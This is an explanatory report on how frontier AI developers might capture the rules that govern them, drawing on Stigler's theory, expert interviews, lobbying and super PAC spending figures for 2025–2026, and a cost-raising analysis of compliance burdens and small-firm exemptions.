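# Regulatory capture risk when AI developers help write their own rules

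## What is regulatory capture, and how could one recognise it?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, lorries and oil refineries. It applies to artificial intelligence because staff at the few companies that train the most capable models know far more than any official about how those models behave and what a given safety measure would cost. Governments need that knowledge to regulate the models, so they ask the companies for it. But the companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from the wording of the rules, so legislators get their best-informed advice from people with a stake in the outcome. Some critics fear that the companies will use their access to shut out competitors, and others that they will use it to keep the rules weak.

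Several terms recur in these disputes. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws usually identify these companies by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer, and sometimes by revenue. Lawmakers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. Licensing means requiring official permission before anyone trains or releases a model. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. States can go further than a federal floor but not a federal ceiling. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, as opposed to one trying to enter or catch up.

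### Stigler's claim

For much of the twentieth century, most economists saw regulation as the way governments correct market failures, such as when a factory does not pay for its smoke or a seller knows more than a buyer. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022), a collection of essays by economists, lawyers and political scientists, describes the regulator in this view as a benevolent planner.

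In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. Stigler asked why politically powerful industries so seldom seek cash instead. He used the example of the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have satisfied the industry equally well. He argued that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new entrant. He therefore hypothesised that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, though it is now hard to discuss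 one without the other.

Capture can persist in a democracy because the losses are spread across many people while the gains go to a few. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses $2 and each firm gains $20 million. A customer has little reason to spend an evening reading the draft rule to save $2, while each firm can afford full-time staff to work on it. The five firms can also agree on who pays for the lobbying, but 50 million customers cannot, since each would benefit from a victory whether or not they had contributed. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem of collective action in 1965, and Stigler built on his work. Sam Peltzman, who later extended Stigler's theory to include more interest groups, calls the customers "rationally ignorant" in his essay for Lancieri and colleagues, a term he takes from Anthony Downs.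 In Stigler's account, politicians respond to these incentives because a representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, and cannot win an election on the gratitude of voters who each saved a little.

Frontier AI developers fit the description of the five firms rather well. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), a law professor's case against writing new statutes for new technologies, concludes that large technology firms are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to the general law of tort, contract and crime. This argument is about where capture is likely and does not show that it has happened.

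Stigler overclaimed. Cary Coglianese, another contributor to the Stigler collection, points out that the evidence in the 1971 article (some simple regressions on truck weight limits and occupational licences) was thin by Stigler's own admission. He adds that within about a decade the United States had dismantled much of the regulation of airlines, trucking and natural gas that had supposedly protected incumbents. Peltzman rejects the idea that industries generally ask for regulation, because too many have fought it, including the consumer reforms of the Progressive Era, the labour laws of the New Deal and the social regulation of the 1970s. But he thinks the theory is right that once a regulator exists, the industry will have a prominent say in what it does, and any other group that wants a hearing will have to organise for one. On this view, a developer that fights a bill in the legislature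 and later helps to write the guidance under it is behaving normally.

### Influence without payment

In Stigler's account, industries give political parties votes and money in exchange for favourable rules. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this classic account with newer theories in which an industry somehow gets its regulators to think as it does. This can happen without any payment, and the regulators may be honest.

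Information is the plainest route to regulatory capture. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, traces the problem in the United States to Congress and the courts, which have not required anyone to filter the information agencies receive. Participants therefore do better to file too much than too little. Agencies have to consider all of it, and a consumer group with two lawyers cannot keep up. In a shorter version (2011), Wagner describes how the resulting decisions become obscure to all but the best-informed insiders.

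An agency may also have too little knowledge of its own. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a 2014 volume they edited, Moss and Carpenter report the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of complex industries need specialised information held by the firms, so their decisions can seem to favour the industry even when they pursue the public interest. McCarty adds that a rule tilted towards the industry may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. This argument seems to apply to AI. If it does, regulating developers at all means accepting some tilt towards them, and a tilt alone is weak evidence of capture. Moss and Carpenter think the problem can be overcome. They cite American drug regulation as a complex field where the information produced by regulation has outweighed the problem.

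Another form is what James Kwak calls cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argues that regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone they know socially. Part of the support comes from laboratory experiments. In one, people took a trivia quiz and the experimenters then named some of them "stars", in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak's evidence from banking is more anecdotal. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. In 2010, when staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, one of its executives introduced himself to a person he took for a visitor. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you,"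 but in fact worked for the bank regulator.

Most people who have worked near a regulator will recognise something in this account, but experiments in which an arbitrary label shifts small sums between strangers do not show that status shifted any banking rule. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes, and that data on whose children go to school with whose are hard to find. Kwak replies that a government which guards only against bribery remains vulnerable to cultural capture. That seems right as advice on how to design an agency, but a charge of cultural capture against a particular agency is very hard to prove and just as hard to rebut.

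In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described another pattern, which he called "Bootleggers and Baptists". In parts of the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban and monitored its enforcement, while the bootleggers lobbied quietly. The two groups did not need to meet. According to Yandle's theory, such pairings win more often than either side would alone, and they tend to produce a worse rule than the moral purpose needs. For example, a tax on Sunday sales might have cut Sunday drinking as much as a ban, and the money could have gone to alcoholism treatment instead of to bootleggers.

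In AI, the Baptists would be the researchers and campaigners who fear that advanced models could do great harm, and the bootleggers would be any developers that expect a safety law to hurt their rivals. The comparison is useful but limited. Nobody has systematically tested the theory, and writers have applied it to clean air, tobacco, wine, blood donation and many other things that Americans regulate, so it does not distinguish much between cases. Nor does a developer's commercial interest in a safety law show that the researchers and campaigners are wrong about the danger. Yandle's example does give people a reason to ask, of any safety rule with commercial backers, whether another rule would protect people as well and enrich those backers less.

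### Higher barriers or weaker rules

Stigler worried about barrier-raising capture, in which firms obtain rules that burden newcomers or rivals more than themselves. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes a second form, corrosive capture, which this report calls rule-weakening capture. In this form, industry influence leaves rules absent, lax or unenforced compared with what the legislature intended or what the public interest requires. Federal preemption of state law can be a tool for it. For example, in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal bank regulators exempted the lenders they supervised from state mortgage laws. Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it.

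People who accuse AI companies of capture often conflate the two charges, but each implies different laws. If developers are raising barriers, they should support demanding laws that hurt small firms most. We would expect licences, and paperwork that costs a company of twenty people as much as a company of five thousand. Compute thresholds would be low enough to catch challengers. The laws might also impose duties that no publisher of an open-weight model can meet, such as withdrawing a model that other people have already downloaded. Large developers would oppose exemptions for small ones.

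If developers are weakening rules, there should be much less law. We would expect voluntary commitments instead of legal duties, definitions that cover almost nobody, small fines, and regulators without the staff or power to inspect. A federal ceiling would override stricter state laws and put little in their place. The political alliances should also differ. Carpenter and Moss observe that firms can easily unite behind less regulation because it saves them all money, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others. Most AI developers should therefore be on the same side in a campaign to weaken rules, while a campaign to raise barriers should set the largest developers against start-ups and open-weight publishers.

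A company can seek both barriers against rivals and weak regulation of itself, at different times or in different clauses of one bill. Its support for a law does not show which it is seeking. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created the first federal regulator of railways. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was "almost entirely nominal" but satisfied the popular demand for supervision, and that the commission would come to share the railways' view as it aged. He valued a weak regulator as protection against a strong one, not as a barrier against other railways. To judge an AI developer's endorsement of a bill, one therefore has to read the bill and ask what would probably have passed without it.

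### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss wrote because they thought people diagnosed capture far too easily. In their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The definition covers legislatures as well as agencies, and they allow that other interests, such as trade unions or activists, can capture a rule too. To show that it has happened, an accuser should establish three things:

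- what the public interest is in the case, in terms definite enough for evidence or argument to refute;
- that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- that the industry acted, and meant, to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first item on the list is already hard to apply to AI, because people disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced models are. A licence for training them may be prudent if the danger is great, but if the danger is slight, the same licence is a barrier to entry presented as a safety measure. Many accusations of capture in AI therefore depend on a view about risk that the accuser has not argued for. Kwak met the same obstacle in banking, where several policies that later looked disastrous had been within the range of reasonable disagreement at the time.

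Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express in a formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes. A rule is worth having if B − K reaches some cutoff, η. Capture is strong if it brings the total below the cutoff, so that B − K − C < η, and weak if it does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that benefits are 100, costs are 60 and the cutoff is zero. Capture that causes a loss of 25 leaves a net gain of 15, so the public would do better with a rule free of capture but would still lose from repeal. Capture that causes a loss of 50 leaves a net loss of 10, so the public would be better off with no rule or a new one. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly widespread and that strong capture is rare. If so, evidence that developers have captured an AI law is a reason to repair it, and only sometimes to scrap it.

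The most common mistake is to infer capture from the fact that a firm benefits from a rule. Stigler recommended this inference in 1975, when he wrote that one should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. Daniel Carpenter argues in his contribution to the Stigler collection that the inference is invalid, and he supports this with a mathematical model. In the model, a regulator approves new products under uncertainty and learns from each firm's record. Older firms have longer records, so the regulator is less uncertain about them and treats them more leniently. Incumbents gain a lasting advantage even though the rule was neutral from the start and nobody lobbied. An AI regulator who had already examined five models from one developer would have the same legitimate reason to clear its sixth sooner than a newcomer's first.

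Drug regulation is a real example of this. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman accepts that requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may benefit the public on balance, and also that large firms bear the costs far more easily than small ones. Carpenter adds that the drug makers who stood to gain most from the American laws of 1938 and 1962 fought them hard, so their advantage came from laws they had not wanted. Andrei Shleifer, in the same collection as Carpenter, blames many bad rules on ideology, ignorance or an agency's narrow mission, none of which involves industry.

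David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record of a textbook example of regulatory capture and found essentially no evidence of it. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed the decision to established stations keeping competitors off the air. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and manufacturers.

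Companies do not usually write down that they intend to harm the public, and Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss real cases. In their view, even the closest American case, the Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation of airline routes, falls short on action and intent. A legislator with a vote next month cannot wait for such proof, and Carpenter and Moss accept that practical judgements will nearly always rest on inconclusive data. The three requirements are more useful to that legislator as a list of what to look for than as a standard of proof.

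Halden, an invented company, trains large models and for two years has tested each one before release to see whether it would help an amateur make a pathogen. The test costs $3 million. A legislature is considering a bill that would require the same test of every developer above a compute threshold, and Halden's chief executive praises the bill in public. Halden has good reason to like the bill, because it would pay nothing new, while two smaller rivals that have never run the test would have to spend $3 million on each release.

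If government biologists wrote the requirement, the danger is real, and no cheaper test detects it, then the rule serves the public and Halden's advantage is a by-product. It is capture if the biologists' draft also allowed a $200,000 test that works just as well, and Halden's lobbyists, knowing this, persuaded a committee to delete it to delay rivals by a year. If the cheaper test exists but neither the biologists nor Halden had heard of it, the rule is worse than it should be and Halden profits from it, but there has been no capture. The chief executive could give the same speech in all three cases. One can tell them apart by checking the earlier drafts, the price and accuracy of the alternatives, and the record of who asked for the change.

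## How do AI developers influence the rules, and how much?

Anyone could settle the Halden case by looking up who asked the committee to delete the cheaper test. For real AI developers, only part of that record is public. Witnesses testify on camera and companies file written comments under their own names, but nobody publishes minutes of private conversations over dinner, so the best-documented channels may not be the most influential.

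### What policy experts saw in 2024

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) tried to study unrecorded influence by interviewing people who had observed it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them American: congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers, campaigners and grantmakers. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

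In 15 of the interviews, experts said AI developers influence policy through agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss and which remedies they consider. In 13 they named advocacy through meetings, dinners and briefings. In 10 they raised concerns about academic capture, in which companies shape research by paying for it, and in nine about information management, in which companies withhold or select what outsiders learn about their models. The status of technical experts and chief executives came up in seven, as did influence over the media. Only four experts thought donations were important at the time.

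Interviewees gave specific examples of agenda-setting. Companies told officials that regulation would give China the lead. They also published rules for themselves, such as Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which then became the obvious starting point for anyone drafting a law. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to move an argument into technical detail, where they have better figures than anyone else in the room. The staffer compared this to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

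Most of the experts feared that capture would weaken the rules, leading to lax requirements, exemptions for particular firms, or no regulation at all. Only three discussed the use of policy to hold back competitors, and two of those doubted that it applied. One said that the developers had not yet turned their models into a successful business and so had no market position to protect. The other said that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first argument is much weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have very large businesses to defend. The second still counts somewhat against the idea that paperwork keeps companies out of frontier development, but much less so when the potential competitor is a small firm adapting somebody else's open-weight model.

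Most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warned against saying it had. Two years later, Birhane, Angius and colleagues were less cautious. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) described the companies' control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law.

The 2024 counts record how many experts picked each item from a list, so they measure concern about an item rather than its effect. The sample was not random, and many of the experts worked for organisations that compete with companies for officials' attention. No government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose models, so the experts could say little about enforcement. Events in 2026 have since made the counts on donations out of date.

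### Hearings, meetings and draft text

Congress held much of its early discussion of AI in public. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people, overwhelmingly from the technology industry, testified for about 15 hours in total. Leach argues that these witnesses gave senators an account of what AI is and where it is going that made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. The witness list is good evidence of who had the chance to persuade senators, but weaker evidence that the witnesses shared a message, because the last hearing was devoted to "insiders' perspectives" and people who have left a company do not always support it.

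Private meetings are harder to study. The best figures come from Europe, where senior members of the European Commission register their meetings. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees noted that 77% of the registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. American disclosures are vaguer. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury in the second quarter of 2026. The public does not learn what was said. This matters because, as Wei and colleagues report, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

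Some executives have more formal access. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, treats the appointments as something the companies bought. However, an administration that wanted AI to grow quickly might have appointed the same people without any lobbying.

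Companies also write legislative text. In October 2026 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated in Congress. In a related field, the campaign group Issue One says Meta tried to insert wording into the Senate's negotiations over the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. A European interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the stage before anyone has drafted a proposal may be the most important, because it fixes what the law will look like.

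### Written comments

American agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments on it. Wagner's account of information capture, in which agencies are flooded with information, is largely about this procedure. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of information capture in AI policy.

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file on one proposed rule or request for information. Each of the 40 dealt directly with AI and had led to a published government response. Together they had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped comments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664.

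They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out each sentence that cited a source, along with the source. To check the model, they marked 4,813 citation passages by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false citations and has a maximum of 1. Each source was classified as a research article, legal citation, government resource or website.

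A long comment will usually cite more than a short one, so the comparison has to allow for length. Tran and colleagues fitted a regression that amounts to this:

log(expected citations) = a + b + 1.26 × log(words) + adjustments for the organisation and the docket

Here a is the baseline for a business comment of typical length, since log(words) is measured from its average, and b depends on the type of commenter and is zero for businesses. A business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources. At the same length, a university cited 2.4 times as many, a civil society group 2.3 times, a government body 2.2 times and a trade association 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer, at 0.6 times the business rate. Businesses also relied heavily on websites, while universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

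These results count against the idea that industry captures AI regulators through public comments alone. Information capture requires firms to supply technical evidence that nobody else can match, but in these dockets universities and civil society groups more than matched it. The results also fit the views of the 2024 experts, only one of whom had raised information overload as a problem in AI.

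Still, industry could dominate the record in several ways that the study does not rule out. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, and because the study holds comment length constant, it excludes any advantage they gain by writing more. Citations are also only a rough proxy for information. A developer that describes its own unpublished safety tests cites nothing, yet it gives the agency material that is unavailable anywhere else. The study's "business" category includes any firm that commented on AI, and only a handful of these are frontier developers. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the firms' own rate, so some of the industry's research is submitted under the associations' names.

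Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Businesses did not do so reliably more often than other commenters. Thirty-eight commenters, 5% of those examined, produced 55% of the self-citations. They included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

This evidence does not cover private access. The docket is the only channel open to everyone, and a company whose chief executive can call a cabinet secretary has little need to make its best argument there. A firm might submit a thin comment because it has excellent private access or because it has little to say. Tran and colleagues could not measure how the comments affected regulators because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule. They cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules in other fields, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to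 comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Research money and job moves

Officials who distrust company evidence may turn to academics, but many academics have ties to the companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from a big technology company or worked for one. It gives the example of a 2024 article in which 17 researchers called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of them had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies that regulation might affect.

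Readers of a policy article should know about such ties, though the ties may not have changed its argument. A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a more plausible account of how research funding works, in which companies seldom need to pay people to change their minds because they can find people who already agree with them and fund an advisory post, a professorship or a university partnership. The companies' views then get a larger hearing than they otherwise would, even if every researcher is honest. Academics who study large models also depend on companies for computing power, which tends to favour questions that interest the companies. Three interviewees thought that think tanks were open to the same pressures, but they gave no worked example.

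Cases of people moving between companies and government are better documented. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In the United States, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

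O's case is the stronger evidence because it links a person and a company to a clause. The Microsoft case shows only that the company was represented, and a company of its size might have had two seats anyway. Companies can also pay for staff who stay in government. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 Politico report that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were funding key congressional staff in the AI debate. One interviewee thought that extra technical knowledge in a congressional office made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely, which could reflect either capture or a better understanding of the bill.

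The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door between government and industry mattered in early 2024. Some expected more officials to move to AI companies once there were rules to interpret, because the people who wrote the rules would be valuable to a company whose business depended on a single line. Another expert compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most people who understood the subject had some prospect of working in the industry.

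### Lobbying budgets

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending each quarter, and the sums for AI have grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' 2025 income from AI-related work at almost $130 million, across clients of every kind. According to Issue One, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists in 2022.

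The table gives federal lobbying by six companies, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 13.1 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 9.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 (July–December only) | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The table's 2025 figures for the four largest spenders come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a newsletter article that draws on Bloomberg. Those for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Axios, which gave OpenAI's two quarters in *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). The 2026 figures are Issue One's counts, and the campaign group Tech Oversight republished the first-quarter counts used here. Other counts differ. For the second quarter, Axios reported $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft.

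Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, again the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter. The 23% rise implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the table gives $4.4 million for the same three companies. The Project On Government Oversight must be counting something that Issue One leaves out, perhaps fees to outside firms, so its total is not comparable with the table's figures. Both counts show a clear upward trend.

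In the second quarter, the six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet had 111 of them. Issue One also found that 31 of the 324 worked for outside firms representing two or more of the six companies.

These totals cover everything a company lobbies on, and AI safety is often a small part of it. Meta and Alphabet account for three-fifths of the second-quarter spending in the table. Meta lobbied on children's online safety, privacy and energy as well as AI transparency. Anthropic's topics included export controls, cybersecurity, military procurement and AI in health care, and OpenAI's included copyright and cloud computing. Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's $1.97 million went to lobbying on rules for frontier models.

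### Campaign money

Election spending has changed far more than lobbying since the 2024 interviews. Much of it goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, made before the end of September. The donors it names include Anthropic, OpenAI, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The six companies in the table together spent about a fifth as much on six months of federal lobbying.

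The money went to opposing sides. Leading the Future, a super PAC, is backed by Brockman and by Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), super PACs with such backers aim to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Anthropic, which wants Congress to regulate, gave $40 million in two donations to a rival group, Public First Action, according to the New York Post story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). If both counts are right, donors other than Anthropic gave roughly $140 million, though some of that may have gone to groups other than Leading the Future.

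The two sides clashed most directly in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Groups linked to Anthropic spent about $10 million to help elect him, including $3 million from Public First Action. Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. After the November general election, the news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group that backed Democrats would have looked effective whatever it spent.

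### Companies on opposite sides

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging regulatory capture to establish three things, and spending is evidence mainly for the last, that an industry acted and meant to move policy. A company that gives $20 million to a campaign group does so deliberately, but the donation doesn't show whether policy moved, or whether it moved away from the public interest.

A favour does not always follow a rise in lobbying spending. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline, and the company's lobbying spending reached a record in the same quarter. OpenAI also set a record while the government was delaying its latest model. Some of that money presumably paid for defence against decisions that officials had already made. Low spending is just as hard to interpret, because a senator who admires a chief executive will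 take the executive's call even if the company spends nothing on lobbying.

A headline total of $180 million for the companies' spending can mislead because it combines donations for and against regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's $40 million is a large exception, and the same article notes that some companies favour more oversight. Subtracting one side's spending from the other's wouldn't solve the problem, because a dollar spent attacking a candidate may not sway as many votes as a dollar spent defending him.

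Rivalry between developers gives legislators some protection, since each company has reason to expose the self-interest in its rivals' proposals. It gives less protection to people whom no company represents. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future can fight hard over whether Congress should regulate frontier models and still share an interest in, for example, cheap electricity for data centres or light liability for harm their products cause. If they all wanted a clause, nobody with comparable money would argue against it, and their quarterly lobbying totals would look much the same as if they disagreed.

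## How can a safety rule keep competitors out?

A developer that gets its preferred wording into a law harms its competitors only if the law burdens them more than it burdens the developer. This can happen even when the same wording applies to everyone, usually because compliance has a fixed cost, one that does not grow with the size of the business. A safety report takes about as long to write for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million, so the larger firm spreads the cost over far more sales. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) applies this argument to companies that build large general-purpose models and warns that a heavier compliance burden can entrench monopolies.

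Small firms may also pay more for the same work. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) looks at a Californian requirement that businesses assess risks to their customers' privacy. Officials estimated that this would cost each business $6,768 in the first year, assuming its own staff did the 120 hours of work. A business without such staff would have to hire a consultant, and the same hours would cost $17,760 at the market rate.

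Slow approval does the most harm to firms with little cash. If a regulator took six months to approve each new model, a start-up with no revenue, $30 million in the bank and costs of $5 million a month would run out of money on the day it got permission. An established developer might lose more sales, but it could live on the income from its older models. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out how an approval system for frontier models could work, acknowledges the warning from several analyses that approval may concentrate development in large organisations.

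A standard modelled on one firm's practice requires that firm to change almost nothing, as in the invented case of Halden. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives some developers a mild version of this advantage. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer complies if it puts the same information in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model. Those developers have little to change, while a newcomer has to learn to write one. The advantage is probably small, because the newcomer can read the cards that others have published.

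### When a firm profits from a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman (1983) pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm may do better by making its rivals' business more expensive than by predatory pricing, in which it sells at a loss until they close. Economists who studied how firms exclude rivals used to concentrate on predatory pricing. A firm that raises its rivals' costs does not have to lose money first, and it can profit even if they survive, because firms with higher costs tend to produce less, which lets the price rise. One of the paper's examples was a mandatory product standard, which might exclude rivals and cost the firm promoting it virtually nothing.

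A firm can gain even from a rule that raises its own costs. Its profit is its margin on each unit multiplied by the number of units it sells:

profit = (p − AC) × x

Here p is the market price, AC is the firm's average cost per unit, and x is its output. If a rule raises the price by Δp and the firm's average cost by ΔAC, and the firm keeps its output the same, its profit changes by (Δp − ΔAC) × x. The firm therefore gains if

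Δp > ΔAC

or, in words, if the market price rises by more than the firm's average cost. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, state this condition with derivatives, and give the choice between two regulations as one case that it covers. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a firm that can also adjust its output may do better than the formula allows. It is more likely to hold when the rule cuts rivals' output sharply and adds little to the firm's own costs, and when neither customers nor the remaining rivals respond much to a higher price.

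For example, if a large developer sells a billion units of model use a year at $10 each, a new rule that costs every developer $20 million a year raises that developer's average cost by two cents per unit. The developer gains $30 million a year if the rule drives out enough competition to raise the market price by five cents, but loses $10 million if the price rises by only one cent.

The price might not rise. A fixed cost does not make it more expensive for a surviving rival to serve another customer, so it affects the price mainly by causing some rivals to close or never start. Salop and Scheffman built their theory on variable costs, and *Raising rivals fixed costs* extends it to fixed costs. If several large developers still compete after the small ones have gone, they may keep the price where it was, and each will have paid $20 million without being able to charge more. A developer has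 more to gain from a rule that burdens a rival whose cheap models hold down the developer's prices than from one that drives out start-ups with few customers.

Salop and Scheffman found that economic welfare, meaning the combined gains of customers and firms, could rise or fall. They also thought that regulating one market would probably have unimportant effects on welfare elsewhere. That simplification is reasonable for most product standards, but a rule against AI-assisted bioweapons is meant to protect people who never bought the product.

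### A $20 million rule and an exemption

A safety rule that costs each developer $20 million a year would take 20% of the revenue of a firm with $100 million in annual sales, but only about 0.03% of Anthropic's. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, which is $68 billion a year at that rate. Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a start-up can afford, because many live on investors' money, but investors would also take a cost of that size into account.

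The obvious remedy is to exempt small firms. The RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table applies the hypothetical $20 million cost with and without an exemption at that revenue threshold.

| Annual revenue | Burden if the rule covers everyone | Burden with an exemption up to $500 million |
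|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0 |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0 |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $68 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |

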